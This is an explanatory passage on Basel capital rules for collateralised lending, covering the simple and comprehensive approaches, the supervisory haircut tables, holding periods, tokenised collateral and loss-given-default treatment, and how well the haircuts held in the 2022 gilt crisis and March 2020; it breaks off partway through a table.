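The 20% floor stands in for adjustments that the simple approach leaves out. For example, the Basel Committee says it allows dollar bonds to secure a euro loan with no further deduction because the floor generally applies. For a borrower with a 100% risk weight, the floor has the same effect as assuming that a fifth of the collateral is missing. On €60 million of government bonds, it adds €12 million to risk-weighted assets.

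The floor's effect depends on the borrower's risk weight. For a company with a 50% weight, the floor is equivalent to losing two-fifths of the collateral, and for one with a 20% weight, collateral brings no relief. The price risk of the bonds is the same whoever the borrower is, so the floor is a crude substitute for a haircut. It also has no effect on collateral whose own weight is above 20%. A-rated corporate bonds in a foreign currency get the same 50% weight as those in the loan's currency, with no charge for exchange-rate risk.

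### The exceptions to the floor

A bank may apply a 0% risk weight when the loan and the collateral are in the same currency and the collateral is cash on deposit. It may also do so for government bonds that qualify for a 0% risk weight, if it first takes 20% off their market value.

The exception for government bonds doesn't change the requirement in the running example. The €60 million of bonds count as €48 million, which leaves €52 million of the loan risk-weighted at 100%, so the bank needs €4.16 million of capital, the same as under the floor. The exception lowers the requirement when the borrower pledges more than it owes. If the company pledged €125 million of government bonds, their discounted value would cover the whole loan and the requirement would be zero, compared with €1.6 million under the floor.

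The remaining exceptions are for repo-style transactions. A bank may use a 10% weight if the deal meets eight conditions:

- Both sides consist of cash or of government securities with a 0% weight.
- Both sides are in the same currency.
- The deal is overnight, or the parties revalue and remargin it every day.
- If the counterparty misses a margin call, the bank expects to sell within four business days of the last valuation before the miss.
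- The deal settles through a system with a proven record for such transactions.
- The parties use standard market documents.
- The bank can terminate at once if the counterparty fails to deliver cash, securities or margin.
- The bank has an unrestricted legal right to seize and sell the collateral immediately, even if the counterparty is bankrupt.

The last condition describes what Lombard-Wall's lenders lacked in 1982. If the counterparty is also a "core market participant", the weight may fall to 0%. National supervisors decide who belongs to this group, which can include governments, central banks, other banks, securities firms, regulated pension funds and some clearing houses.

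These exceptions have a commercial purpose as well as a prudential one. With the floor, a €100 million repo would need €1.6 million of capital. If capital costs ten percentage points a year more than deposits, as in the earlier example, the floor adds €160,000 a year to the bank's costs, or 0.16% of the sum lent. Banks often earn less than that on lending against government bonds, so the floor could make much of this business unprofitable. The conditions limit the exceptions to deals in which the bank should be able to recover its money within days.

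If a bank arranges a repo between a customer and a third party and guarantees that the third party will perform, the Committee requires the bank to calculate capital as if it had entered the repo itself.

### Admitting new kinds of collateral

Because the list is closed, a new type of asset counts only when regulators decide it belongs to an existing category or add a new one. Cryptoassets are the most recent case. Under the Basel Committee's *Cryptoasset exposures* chapter, in force since 1 January 2026, the only cryptoassets that can serve as collateral are tokenised versions of assets already on the list. A tokenised bond, for example, is an ordinary bond whose ownership record sits on a distributed ledger, a database that many computers maintain together. Bitcoin, which has no issuer and no asset behind it, does not count as collateral.

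A token must give its holder the same level of legal rights as the ordinary asset, including rights in a bankruptcy. It fails if the holder must convert it into the ordinary asset to get those rights, or if its design adds the risk that another party will default. The Committee also requires enforceable rights, final settlement, a network without material risks to transfers, and proper oversight of the firms that run the system. The bank assesses the token, but its supervisor can overrule the bank at any time.

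Passing these tests lets a bank hold a tokenised bond on the same terms as an ordinary one, but it does not make the token eligible collateral. The bank must also check how quickly it could seize and sell the token, and how deep the market would be in a downturn. Fewer investors may be able to hold the token than the bond, so the two could trade differently even with identical legal rights. The token counts only if the bank can confirm that, in distressed markets, its price would not be materially more volatile than the bond's and selling it would not take materially longer. Supervisors may make an exception for banks on the internal ratings-based approach, letting them reflect the difference in their own estimates of loss given default.

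Stablecoins, tokens designed to keep a fixed value against something such as the dollar, do not count as collateral, even if the holder can exchange them for eligible assets. The Basel Committee explains that redemption may add counterparty risk that holding the assets directly does not. A bank could get capital relief if a borrower pledged €60 million of government bonds, but not if the borrower pledged €60 million of a stablecoin backed by the same bonds, because the bank would also rely on the firm that redeems the coins. The rule is strict, since the Committee could have given the covered part of the loan the redeemer's risk weight, as it does for a deposit at another bank.

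These rules may change. In March 2026 the governors and supervisors who oversee the Committee endorsed a review of parts of the cryptoasset standard (Basel Committee, *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III*, 2026). Trade groups including ISDA have asked for a pause and a rewrite, arguing that the standard is so punitive that it pushes crypto business out of banks (FindKnowDo, *Trade Groups Press Basel Committee to Rework Cryptoasset Standards*). The review was still under way in late November (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up*, 2026), and the Committee had promised an update by the end of the year.

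American regulators have taken a simpler line on tokenised securities. On 5 March 2026 the three federal banking agencies published answers to common questions, which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, summarises in *Regulatory Capital* (2026). Banks should treat a token like the ordinary security if it gives its holder identical legal rights, whether the ledger is open to everyone or only to approved users. As collateral, the token can also reduce a bank's capital requirement if it meets the existing definition of financial collateral and the rule's other conditions. The answers do not cover tokens with different rights, and it is unclear how strictly the agencies will read "identical", according to Mondaq's *Federal bank regulators clarify capital treatment of tokenized securities*.

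The two approaches could give different results for a tokenised government bond that has the same legal rights as the ordinary bond but only a handful of traders. Under the Basel text, the bank would have to show that it could sell the token in a crisis about as easily as the ordinary bond. The American answers start from equal treatment, so a bank could probably give the token the same credit as the ordinary bond once it met the general conditions. That is reasonable if the bank can quickly swap the token for the ordinary bond and sell that. If it cannot, identical rights do not guarantee a buyer, and the Basel test is safer until such tokens have been through a market crisis.

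## Discounting collateral under the comprehensive approach

The comprehensive approach accounts for how far the price of a pledged security might fall before the bank can sell it, which the simple approach does not. For the €60 million of A-rated corporate bonds in the running example, the minimum capital is about €4 million, compared with €5.6 million under the simple approach.

### The formula

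The bank first calculates the exposure that remains after collateral, which the Basel Committee writes as E*:

E* = max{0, E × (1 + He) − C × (1 − Hc − Hfx)}

E is the current value of what the bank has lent, and C is the current value of the collateral. Hc is the haircut for the type of collateral. Hfx is a further haircut that applies only when the collateral and loan are in different currencies. He is a haircut on the exposure, for deals in which the bank has lent securities that may rise in price before it can replace them. For a cash loan, He is zero, because €100 million of cash is still €100 million when the borrower defaults. The bank multiplies E* by the borrower's risk weight and then by 8%.

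Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), follows the Basel text almost paragraph by paragraph in *Credit Risk-Standardized Approach* (2026), its draft guideline for 2027. In a footnote it rearranges the formula into a sum, which is easier to interpret:

E* = (E − C) + E × He + C × Hc + C × Hfx

The first term is the gap between loan and collateral at today's prices. The other three allow for the exposure growing, the collateral losing value and the exchange rate moving against the bank. Because the terms are added, the formula assumes that all three happen together and in full. If bond prices and exchange rates moved independently, adding their haircuts would overstate the risk. Haircuts of 12% and 8% would then combine to about 14%, not 20%.

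The max{0, …} means that collateral worth more than the loan cannot reduce the exposure below zero. A bank cannot use the surplus on one customer's loan to reduce its requirement on another's.

### The main haircut table

In countries that let banks use credit ratings for regulatory purposes, these are the haircuts, in per cent:

| Rating of the security | Time left to maturity | Governments | Other issuers | Securitisations |
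|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA to AA–, or A-1 | Up to 1 year | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| | 1 to 3 years | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| | 3 to 5 years | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| | 5 to 10 years | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| | Over 10 years | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| A+ to BBB–, A-2, A-3 or P-3, and eligible unrated bank bonds | Up to 1 year | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| | 1 to 3 years | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| | 3 to 5 years | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| | 5 to 10 years | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| | Over 10 years | 6 | 20 | 24 |
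| BB+ to BB– | Any | 15 | Not eligible | Not eligible |

| Other collateral | Haircut |
|---|---|
| Cash in the same currency | 0 |
| Main-index shares and convertible bonds, and gold | 20 |
| Other shares and convertible bonds listed on a recognised exchange | 30 |
| Investment funds | The highest haircut on anything the fund may buy |

Haircuts on bonds rise with the time left to maturity, since a one-point rise in yields cuts the value of a seven-year bond by roughly 6% and that of a one-year bond by about 1%. They also rise as ratings fall, since nervous investors tend to sell weaker issuers' bonds first. Securitisations get at least twice the haircut of ordinary company bonds in nearly every row of the supervisory table.

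The rating bands are wide, so a seven-year company bond has the same 12% haircut whether it is rated A+ or BBB–, although its risk weight under the simple approach would be 50% at A+ and 75% at BBB–. If AA-rated bonds secured the example loan, the requirement would be €3.61 million, and a downgrade to A would raise it by €0.4 million. A downgrade from BBB– to BB+, which makes the bonds ineligible, would raise it by €4 million, to the full €8 million.

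A fund's haircut depends on what its manager is allowed to buy. A fund that holds only short-term government bonds still gets a 20% haircut if its mandate also permits main-index shares. If the bank knows enough about the fund's holdings to use the look-through approach, which treats them as if the bank held them directly, it may instead use a weighted average of their haircuts.

The same averaging applies when a borrower pledges a mixture of assets. If the company's €60 million consisted of €40 million of the A-rated bonds and €20 million of main-index shares, the haircut would be two-thirds of 12% plus one-third of 20%, or 14.7%. The haircut does not depend on the number of issuers, so €60 million of one company's bonds gets the same haircut as €1 million of bonds from each of sixty companies, provided their ratings and maturities match. The Committee leaves banks to manage the risk of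 relying on too few issuers through their own concentration limits.

A second table applies in countries that bar the use of ratings. For government bonds, it uses the issuer's risk weight instead of the rating. A weight of 0% corresponds to the top band, 20% and 50% to the middle band, and 100% to the 15% haircut. For company and bank bonds, it has a single investment-grade column, with the same haircuts as the A+ to BBB– band above. Bonds of more than ten years from a company that would be rated AAA elsewhere therefore take a 20% haircut instead of 12%. Both tables are unchanged in the Basel Committee's version for November 2028.

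### The currency haircut

If the collateral and the loan are in different currencies, the bank adds a haircut of 8%. The figure is the same for every pair of currencies, so collateral for a euro loan gets the same currency haircut whether it is in the Danish krone, which the Danish central bank keeps within a narrow range against the euro, or the Turkish lira, which has lost most of its value in a few years. The haircut also applies to cash, so a dollar deposit securing a euro loan is discounted by 8% for the exchange rate even though it has no haircut for price changes.

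OSFI adds that, for derivatives, cash the parties exchange to cover daily gains and losses is exempt from the currency haircut if the contract lists its currency. Cash posted in advance to cover future losses is subject to the haircut if its currency differs from the one in which the bank would submit its claim after a default.

### Holding periods and the square-root rule

Every figure in the tables, and the 8% for currency, assumes that the bank revalues and remargins daily and needs ten business days to close out and sell. The holding period is this interval. The Committee sets a different minimum for each type of deal:

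| Transaction | Minimum holding period | Condition | A 12% haircut becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repo-style transaction | 5 business days | Daily remargining | 8.5% |
| Other capital-market transactions, such as derivatives and margin lending | 10 business days | Daily remargining | 12.0% |
| Secured lending | 20 business days | Daily revaluation | 17.0% |

Repos and other capital-market deals have contracts that let each side call for more collateral as prices move, but ordinary secured loans generally do not. Without such a clause, a lender's collateral can lose value for weeks while the borrower keeps up its payments, and the lender has no right to sell it until the borrower defaults.

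To convert a ten-day haircut into one for another period, the bank uses this formula:

H = H10 × √((NR + TM − 1) / 10)

H10 is the haircut from the table and TM is the minimum holding period for the type of deal. NR is the number of business days between remarginings or, for secured loans, between revaluations. With daily revaluation NR is 1, so the number under the root is TM divided by 10. If the bank revalues every 20 business days, the formula adds 19 days to the holding period, because the collateral may have been falling for that long before the bank finds out.

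The square root comes from assuming that each day's price change is independent of the previous day's. Some of the ups and downs then cancel out, so the typical move over 20 days is only 1.41 times the typical move over ten. In a panic, when one day's fall brings on the next, prices can move further than this, leaving the scaled haircut too small.

### The running example

The company's A-rated corporate bonds have seven years left to maturity. The loan and the bonds are in euros, and the bank revalues the bonds every day. The table gives 12%, and the deal is secured lending, so TM is 20:

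Hc = 12% × √((1 + 20 − 1) / 10) = 16.97%

E* = €100m − €60m × (1 − 16.97%) = €50.18m

minimum capital = €50.18m × 100% × 8% = €4.01m

If the company defaulted and the bank sold the bonds at a 17% loss, it would recover €49.8 million and still be owed €50.2 million. The bank holds the same 8% in capital against that sum as it would against any unsecured loan to the company.

Suppose the bonds are in dollars. The 8% currency haircut also assumes a ten-day holding period, so the bank scales it to 11.3%. The two haircuts add up to 28.3%, which leaves €43.0 million of the collateral. E* rises to €57.0 million and the capital requirement to €4.56 million.

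Revaluing less often has a larger effect than it might seem:

| Business days between revaluations | Haircut on the bonds | Capital, bonds in euros | Capital, bonds in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.0% | €4.01m | €4.56m |
| 5 (weekly) | 18.6% | €4.09m | €4.69m |
| 20 (monthly) | 23.7% | €4.34m | €5.10m |
| 60 (about a quarter) | 33.7% | €4.82m | €5.90m |
| 120 (about half a year) | 44.7% | €5.35m | €6.78m |

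Revaluing weekly instead of daily requires only €80,000 more capital, so a bank with few such loans may reasonably decide that daily pricing isn't worth the trouble. Revaluing monthly requires €320,000 more than revaluing daily. At long intervals, the haircuts on volatile collateral can exceed 100%. Unlisted currencies aside, the haircuts on shares outside the main indices, pledged against a loan in another currency, would reach 142% with half-yearly revaluation. The formula would then make the exposure larger than the loan, but under the Committee's general rule protection may never increase the requirement, so the bank gets no credit for the collateral.

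The requirement also changes over the life of the loan. If the bonds fell by 10% to €54 million, the bank would apply the same 17.0% haircut to the lower value and its capital requirement would rise to €4.41 million, even though the borrower was no more likely to default. After two years, the bonds will have five years left and will move into the 3-to-5-year row. This will halve their haircut and reduce the requirement to €3.61 million if their market value is still €60 million.

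### When the bank must assume a longer period

Traders usually have many deals with each counterparty under one netting agreement, and the Committee calls such a group a netting set. If a netting set mixes repos with other capital-market transactions, the minimum holding period is ten days for all of it. The Committee lengthens the period further in these cases:

- **More than 5,000 trades.** If a netting set exceeds this number at any point in a quarter, the holding period is 20 business days for the whole of the next quarter.
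- **Illiquid collateral.** A single trade with illiquid collateral raises the period for the entire netting set to 20 days. Collateral is illiquid if, in stressed markets, a firm could not obtain several price quotations within two days without moving the market or accepting a discount. Trades that the parties do not value daily are one example.
- **Margin disputes.** If the bank has had more than two disputes over margin calls on a netting set in the past two quarters, and they lasted longer than the time it expected to need for closing out the trades, it must double the holding period for the next two quarters.

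A repo netting set backed by the seven-year bonds would normally have a haircut of 8.5%. A 20-day holding period raises it to 17.0%. If the set also had a record of long disputes, the holding period would be 40 days and the haircut 24.0%, almost three times the normal one.

The first two triggers are blunt. A bank's risk does not double between its 5,000th trade and its 5,001st, and a bank near the threshold has a reason to stop trading or split its business between two agreements. The rule on illiquid collateral gives it a similar reason to move trades with such collateral into a separate netting set, which would be sensible because the delay in selling those assets would no longer affect the other trades.

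The dispute rule relies on better evidence, because it uses what happened between these two parties. If they argued for weeks over a bond's value while both were solvent, there is already reason to doubt that the bank could settle everything within five days of a default, when settling would be harder. The penalty also ends automatically if the disputes stop. The rule's weakness is that the bank's own estimate of the closing-out time determines which disputes count, so a bank with a longer estimate will record fewer of them.

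### Lending securities instead of cash

He matters when the bank hands over securities. Suppose it lends €100 million of A-rated seven-year corporate bonds to another bank for a fee and receives €105 million of AAA-rated seven-year government bonds as collateral, with daily remargining. This is a repo-style transaction, so the haircuts shrink from 12% to 8.49% and from 4% to 2.83%:

E* = €100m × (1 + 8.49%) − €105m × (1 − 2.83%) = €6.46m

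At today's prices, the lender has €5 million more collateral than it needs. The formula allows for a rise in the price of the bonds the lender must buy back after a default and a simultaneous fall in the price of the bonds it would sell to pay for them. With a 30% risk weight for the other bank, the minimum capital is about €155,000.

That covers only the risk that the other bank fails. The lender will get the same corporate bonds back, so it still bears the risk that their issuer defaults. It must hold capital against that risk too, another €4 million at a 50% weight. The Committee likewise requires capital from both the party that provides the cash in a repo and the party that provides the securities.

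A bank that lends securities not on the eligible list applies a 30% haircut to them. If it receives such securities as collateral, it cannot count them at all. Both rules are conservative because a price the bank knows little about could rise or fall.

The supervisor may set the haircut at zero for a repo-style transaction if it meets the eight conditions that exempt it from the floor under the simple approach and the counterparty is a core market participant. Without the zero haircut, a bank that lent €100 million to another bank against AAA-rated seven-year government bonds of the same value would need about €68,000 of capital.

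A supervisor may also exempt repos in its own government's securities, and other supervisors can let their banks use that exemption. OSFI exempts repos in the bonds of Canada and its provinces. It lists six of the usual eight conditions for this exemption, leaving out the requirements that the bank be able to terminate the deal at once and to seize the collateral immediately, though the general rules on enforceability still apply. OSFI also explains that a bank must be able to sell the collateral within four business days but does not always have to do so.

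### Compared with the simple approach

When collateral is worth less than the loan, the simple approach reduces risk-weighted assets by C × (r − g), where r is the borrower's risk weight and g is the collateral's. The comprehensive approach reduces them by C × r × (1 − H). The two reductions are equal when H = g/r, so the simple approach works like a haircut of g/r. For A-rated corporate bonds and a borrower with a 100% risk weight, that haircut is 50%, about three times the 17.0% in the example.

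The table below repeats the comparison for other collateral worth €60 million, with daily revaluation and, for bonds, seven years to maturity:

| Collateral | Simple approach | Comprehensive approach |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at the lending bank | €3.2m | €3.2m |
| AAA government bonds | €4.16m | €3.47m |
| A-rated bank bonds | €4.64m | €4.01m |
| A-rated corporate bonds | €5.6m | €4.01m |
| BBB-rated corporate bonds | €6.8m | €4.01m |
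| BB-rated government bonds | €8m | €4.22m |
| Main-index shares | €8m | €4.56m |
| Other listed shares | €8m | €5.24m |

The comprehensive approach gives more relief than the simple approach in every row except cash, and the difference is largest where the collateral has a high risk weight. The relief also varies less between borrowers. Under the comprehensive approach, the bonds in the example remove half of the requirement for any borrower. Under the simple approach, they remove 30% of it for a company with a 100% risk weight and none of it for a company with a 50% risk weight.

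The simple approach can still give a lower figure when the issuer is very safe but the price of its bonds is volatile. For example, AAA corporate bonds in a foreign currency with more than ten years to run have a risk weight of 20%, so the simple approach gives €4.16 million. The comprehensive approach applies haircuts of 17.0% for price and 11.3% for currency, which gives €4.56 million. The bank cannot choose the lower figure for each loan, because it must use one approach throughout its banking book.

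Which figure is more accurate depends on whether the bank is more worried about falling bond prices or about the issuer defaulting. The comprehensive approach measures what the bonds might fetch when the bank sells them. Beyond the haircut, it makes no allowance for the issuer defaulting in the same weeks as the borrower, so BBB-rated bonds count as much as A+ bonds. The simple approach treats default risk severely but leaves out price changes. For a lender that holds mostly long-dated bonds from strong issuers, the comprehensive approach is more informative, even if it raises the requirement.

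### Mistakes that are easy to make

Most errors in this calculation come from using the right number in the wrong place. The first two rows use the example with bonds in euros, the next two use bonds in dollars, and the last uses monthly revaluation in euros:

| Mistake | Wrong capital | Correct capital |
|---|---|---|
| Using the 12% from the table without scaling it to 20 days | €3.78m | €4.01m |
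| Looking up the row for the loan's maturity (four years) instead of the bond's (seven) | €3.61m | €4.01m |
| Scaling the bond haircut but leaving the currency haircut at 8% | €4.40m | €4.56m |
| Multiplying the two haircuts together instead of adding them | €4.47m | €4.56m |
| Counting 30 calendar days in a month instead of 20 business days | €4.48m | €4.34m |

All but the last of these mistakes make the bank look safer than it is. A bank that built the first one into its software would understate the requirement on every secured loan it revalued daily. The difference seems small for one loan, but for a €10 billion portfolio like the example, the shortfall would be about €24 million.

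A bank can also get the haircuts right but then count the collateral twice by giving the covered part of the loan the bonds' risk weight, as in the simple approach. E* already excludes the covered part, and the borrower's weight applies to all of E*. A bank that revalues its bonds daily but updates their ratings quarterly could also keep counting bonds that lost their eligibility weeks earlier.

### Invoices, buildings and machinery

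Receivables (unpaid invoices) and machines do not reduce a bank's capital requirement under the standardised approach. A bank may count them as collateral under the foundation internal ratings-based approach, in which it estimates the borrower's probability of default but takes the loss given default from the rules. The Basel Committee's *CRE32 IRB approach* requires such collateral to meet further minimum conditions and bars banks on the foundation approach from using the simple approach.

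Here the exposure stays at its full amount, and the collateral lowers the loss given default (LGD) instead. The bank splits the loan into a secured and an unsecured part and takes a weighted average:

LGD* = LGDU × EU / (E × (1 + HE)) + LGDS × ES / (E × (1 + HE))

ES is the collateral after its haircut, up to the size of the exposure, and EU is the rest of the exposure. HE is again zero for a cash loan. LGDU is the loss rate on an unsecured loan, which is 40% for senior loans to ordinary companies, 45% for senior loans to banks and other financial firms, and 75% for subordinated loans. LGDS is the loss rate that the Committee assumes on the secured part:

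| Collateral | Loss rate on the secured part | Haircut |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible financial collateral | 0% | As in the comprehensive approach, with the same scaling |
| Receivables | 20% | 40% |
| Residential or commercial real estate | 20% | 40% |
| Other physical collateral | 25% | 40% |
| Ineligible collateral | Not applicable | 100% |

If the company pledges €60 million of receivables, the 40% haircut leaves €36 million. The other €64 million of the loan is unsecured:

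LGD* = 40% × 64/100 + 20% × 36/100 = 25.6% + 7.2% = 32.8%

With the 1% probability of default used earlier, the requirement falls in the same proportion, from €7.9 million to €6.5 million. Machinery worth €60 million would lower the LGD to 34.6% and the requirement to €6.8 million. The A-rated bonds, with their 17.0% haircut and no further loss, would lower the LGD to 20.1% and the requirement to €4.0 million.

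The Committee therefore discounts receivables twice. The haircut allows for the collateral being worth less than its stated value, and the loss rate assumes that the bank still loses a fifth of the secured part. Together they mean that €1 of receivables lowers the LGD by as much as 30 cents of cash, since €18 million of cash would also reduce it to 32.8%. For machinery the figure is 22.5 cents. These discounts will probably not seem excessive to banks that have tried to collect from a failed company's customers, who dispute invoices, claim that goods were faulty, or set what they owe against what the company owes them.

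Still, the same 40% haircut applies to very different assets. An invoice that a supermarket chain will pay in 30 days gets the same haircut as an office building in a town with falling rents. Unlike the haircuts on securities, it doesn't vary with maturity or rating. Pledging more collateral also lowers the LGD only until the secured part reaches the full €100 million, which takes about €167 million of receivables. The LGD is then 20%.

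When a borrower pledges several types of collateral, the bank works through them one at a time, subtracting each from the unsecured part. If the company added €30 million of cash to its receivables, the unsecured part would shrink to €34 million and the LGD to 20.8%. The order makes no difference in that case, but it does when the collateral covers more than the loan. With €80 million of cash and €60 million of receivables, a bank that starts with the cash gets an LGD of 4%, while one that starts with the receivables gets 7.2%. The Committee does not prescribe an order, so a bank has an incentive to start with the collateral that has the lowest loss rate.

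Banks permitted to use the advanced version estimate LGD from their own records of past defaults, subject to minimum values. For loans to companies, the minimums are 25% on the unsecured part, 10% on the part secured by receivables or real estate, 15% for other physical collateral and 0% for financial collateral. OSFI's guideline for 2026, *Credit Risk* (2025), adds a minimum of 25% for loans secured by intangible assets. The minimum for a partly secured loan is a weighted average that uses the same 40% haircut. With €60 million of receivables, this minimum is 19.6%, which would allow a requirement as low as €3.9 million if the bank's data supported it. A bank that has good data on unsecured loans but too few defaults to measure the effect of collateral may use its own unsecured estimate in the foundation formula.

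The limit on the total benefit from models matters here because it is based on a standardised calculation in which receivables do not reduce the capital requirement. For the example loan, 72.5% of the standardised €8 million is €5.8 million. If the bank's whole portfolio looked like this loan, the limit would not affect the foundation result of €6.5 million, but the bank would have to hold €5.8 million per loan instead of the advanced result of €3.9 million. The same company's A-rated bonds would avoid this problem because they also reduce the standardised figure.

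## Where the haircut numbers come from and how well they have held

The supervisory haircuts determine how much most collateral is worth to a bank. The Basel Committee has published little about how it arrived at them, but it has explained what they are meant to cover, and market prices since then allow a rough test of whether they do.

### What a haircut is meant to cover

In its 2001 paper, the Basel Committee wrote that it had set the standard haircuts at approximately a 99% confidence level over ten business days, which means a security's price should fall by more than its haircut in only one ten-day period out of a hundred. A year contains about 25 such periods, so the price would breach a perfectly calibrated haircut about once every four years. The bank loses money only if the borrower defaults at the same time. A single breach is therefore weak evidence against a haircut. The size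 of the breaches and whether borrowers tend to default during them matter more.

The Committee then adjusted the figures because price records understate two risks. A bank that must sell a failed borrower's entire holding will often get less than the last recorded price, especially for weaker bonds that few people trade. Price histories also have survivorship bias because bonds that defaulted drop out of the data, which makes the group look less volatile than it was. The Committee had no settled method for either adjustment and asked banks to suggest haircut levels, data sources and methods.

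In December 2014 the Basel Committee recalculated the haircuts on company bonds and shares with a different measure, expected shortfall at the 97.5th percentile, according to its *Revisions to the Standardised Approach for credit risk*. If we had records of 1,000 ten-day periods for a share, the 99% measure would be roughly the tenth-worst loss, and it would be the same whether the nine worse losses were 25% or 60%. Expected shortfall would be the average of the 25 worst losses, so it would be higher if the most extreme losses were larger. If price changes followed a normal distribution, the two measures would be almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. Real prices have more extreme falls than a normal distribution predicts, so expected shortfall usually gives the higher figure.

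The Committee disclosed the new measure in a single footnote, without identifying the securities or the years of data behind it. An outsider can compare the haircuts with later prices but cannot reproduce the calculation.

### How the table has changed

These are the ten-day haircuts, in per cent, that the Committee proposed in 2001, those that applied under Basel II, and the present ones:

| Collateral | 2001 proposal | Basel II | Now |
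|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds, AAA to AA–, over 5 years | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Government bonds, BB+ to BB– | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Company bonds, AAA to AA–, 5 to 10 years | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Company bonds, AAA to AA–, over 10 years | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Company bonds, A+ to BBB–, 1 to 3 years | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Company bonds, A+ to BBB–, 5 to 10 years | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Company bonds, A+ to BBB–, over 10 years | 12 | 12 | 20 |
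| Main-index shares | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Other listed shares | 30 | 25 | 30 |
| Gold | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| Currency mismatch | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The biggest change is for long company bonds. Basel II had a single row for all maturities over five years, so a six-year bond and a thirty-year bond got the same haircut. The current table has separate rows for these maturities, with lower haircuts for some shorter bonds and much higher ones for the longest. The seven-year bonds in the running example keep their 12% haircut. If they had 15 years left to maturity, the capital requirement would have risen from €4.01 million to €4.56 million.

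The Committee proposed haircuts on shares of 20% and 30% in 2001, settled on 15% and 25%, and returned to the original figures after the financial crisis. The 2001 proposal had no separate column for securitisations, which Basel III added after the crisis.

The formula has changed too. In 2001 the Committee proposed dividing the value of collateral by one plus the haircuts, whereas banks now multiply it by one minus the haircuts. The difference is trivial for a 4% haircut but very large for volatile collateral that a bank rarely revalues. A worked example in the 2001 paper has $1,000 of foreign-currency shares, revalued every 90 business days, with haircuts that add up to about 92%. The bank would get credit for $520 under the 2001 formula and less than $80 under the present one.

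The Committee left top-rated government bonds out of the 2014 recalculation because it planned a wider review of how the rules treat governments. That review ended in 2017 with a discussion paper and no agreement on changes. A top-rated thirty-year government bond therefore has a 4% haircut and a thirty-year AAA company bond has 12%, although a rise in interest rates would lower both prices by about the same amount.

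### Why banks could once set their own haircuts

Under Basel II, a bank could ask its supervisor for permission to estimate haircuts from its own price data. The Basel Committee argued in 2001 that this would give banks an incentive to improve how they valued and managed collateral, and that haircuts would adjust automatically when market volatility changed. The standard table, it noted by contrast, stays fixed between reviews even when volatility and liquidity change, and it asked supervisors to watch for banks exploiting the difference.

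According to the Basel Committee's earlier version of the chapter, a bank that estimated its own haircuts had to use the 99th percentile and at least one year of prices, and update its data at least every three months. Supervisors could require a shorter period of data if volatility rose sharply. The bank could estimate one figure for a whole category of bonds rated BBB– or better, but it needed a separate figure for each lower-rated bond and each share. It could not reduce a haircut by assuming that movements in prices and exchange rates offset each other. It also had to use the estimates in its daily risk management, so that it could not keep a separate, more favourable set for the regulator.

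In 2014 the Basel Committee proposed to abolish banks' own haircut estimates, and the final Basel III rules did so. The Committee objected that the choice between several methods was needlessly complex and let banks pick whichever gave the lowest capital requirement. Basel II had tried to prevent this by requiring a bank that estimated haircuts to do so for all its significant portfolios, but the bank could still choose between its estimates, the standard table and, for repos, a model of the whole portfolio. The Committee also held that a standardised approach should not contain internal models. Its second draft of the proposals, *Revisions to the Standardised Approach for credit risk* (2015), was part of a broader effort to reduce differences in risk-weighted assets between banks.

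The evidence for that concern was mostly about banks' estimates of default and loss given default. In 2013 the Committee published a comparison of 32 large banks' estimates for the same borrowers, which found that the differences could move a bank's capital ratio by up to two percentage points in either direction from a 10% benchmark. Those estimates rest on a small number of defaults, whereas haircuts rest on daily prices that anyone can check, so two honest banks have less room to disagree about them. In explaining the change, the Committee offered no comparison of banks' haircuts with the price falls that followed, and the 2001 case for own estimates included none either.

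With its supervisor's approval, a bank may still use the internal models method instead of the haircut table. This method simulates how the bank's exposure to a counterparty could change over time.

### Long gilts in September 2022

On 23 September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. The yield on 30-year government bonds (gilts) had closed at about 3.8% the day before and was about 5% three business days later. That rise cuts the price of a 30-year gilt paying 1.5% a year by about 22%. Ratings agencies placed the United Kingdom in the AA band, so the supervisory haircut was 4% for a ten-day holding period, 2.8% for a repo and 5.7% for a secured loan with daily revaluation.

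Even a repo lender that remargined daily and had received every payment up to the evening before could have lost more than the whole ten-day haircut in one day. Jon Cunliffe, then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told Parliament in a letter that the yield rose by more than 0.35 percentage points on two separate days. A rise of that size would have cut the price of the same gilt by about 7%.

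Borrowers were also close to default at the time. Many pension schemes had invested in liability-driven investment funds, which borrowed through repos to hold more gilts than they could otherwise afford. When gilt prices fell, lenders called for more collateral, the funds sold gilts to raise it, and the sales pushed prices down further. Cunliffe wrote that several funds were likely to have debts larger than their assets by the next morning, and that the banks would probably then have sold the gilts they held as collateral. On 28 September the Bank of England began buying long gilts, and the 30-year yield fell by about a percentage point that day. The lenders did not have to sell, so they avoided the losses that the 4% haircut could have failed to cover.

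The episode was extreme, but a 4% haircut is low for a 30-year bond even in normal markets. The gilt in the example loses about 21% of its value for each percentage point that yields rise, so a rise of 0.19 points uses up the haircut. If yields typically move by 0.05 points a day, the square-root rule gives a typical ten-day move of 0.16 points. If those moves are normally distributed, the loss would exceed 4% in about one ten-day period in nine. A haircut set at 99% confidence, which losses should exceed in only one period in a hundred, would be nearly 8%.

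For a seven-year government bond, by contrast, yields would have to rise by about 0.65 percentage points in ten days to use up the 4% haircut, which is about four times the typical move. The table puts both bonds in the same row, so the haircut is lenient for the longer bond and strict for the seven-year one. A bank that wants to borrow as much as possible for a given amount of price risk therefore has reason to prefer the longest bonds.

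The effect on capital is modest. If the company in the running example pledged €60 million of AAA 30-year government bonds, a 12% haircut would raise the capital requirement from €3.47 million to €4.01 million. The same error matters much more in repos, where loans are often nearly as large as the collateral. In 2014 the Basel Committee asked about ending the exemption that allows a zero haircut on some government-bond repos, but the current rules keep it.

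### March 2020

When the coronavirus spread in early 2020, shares fell quickly enough to exceed the haircuts at every standard holding period. The table shows the largest falls in the S&P 500 index between closing prices in February and March of that year:

| Holding period | Basel II haircut | Present haircut | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
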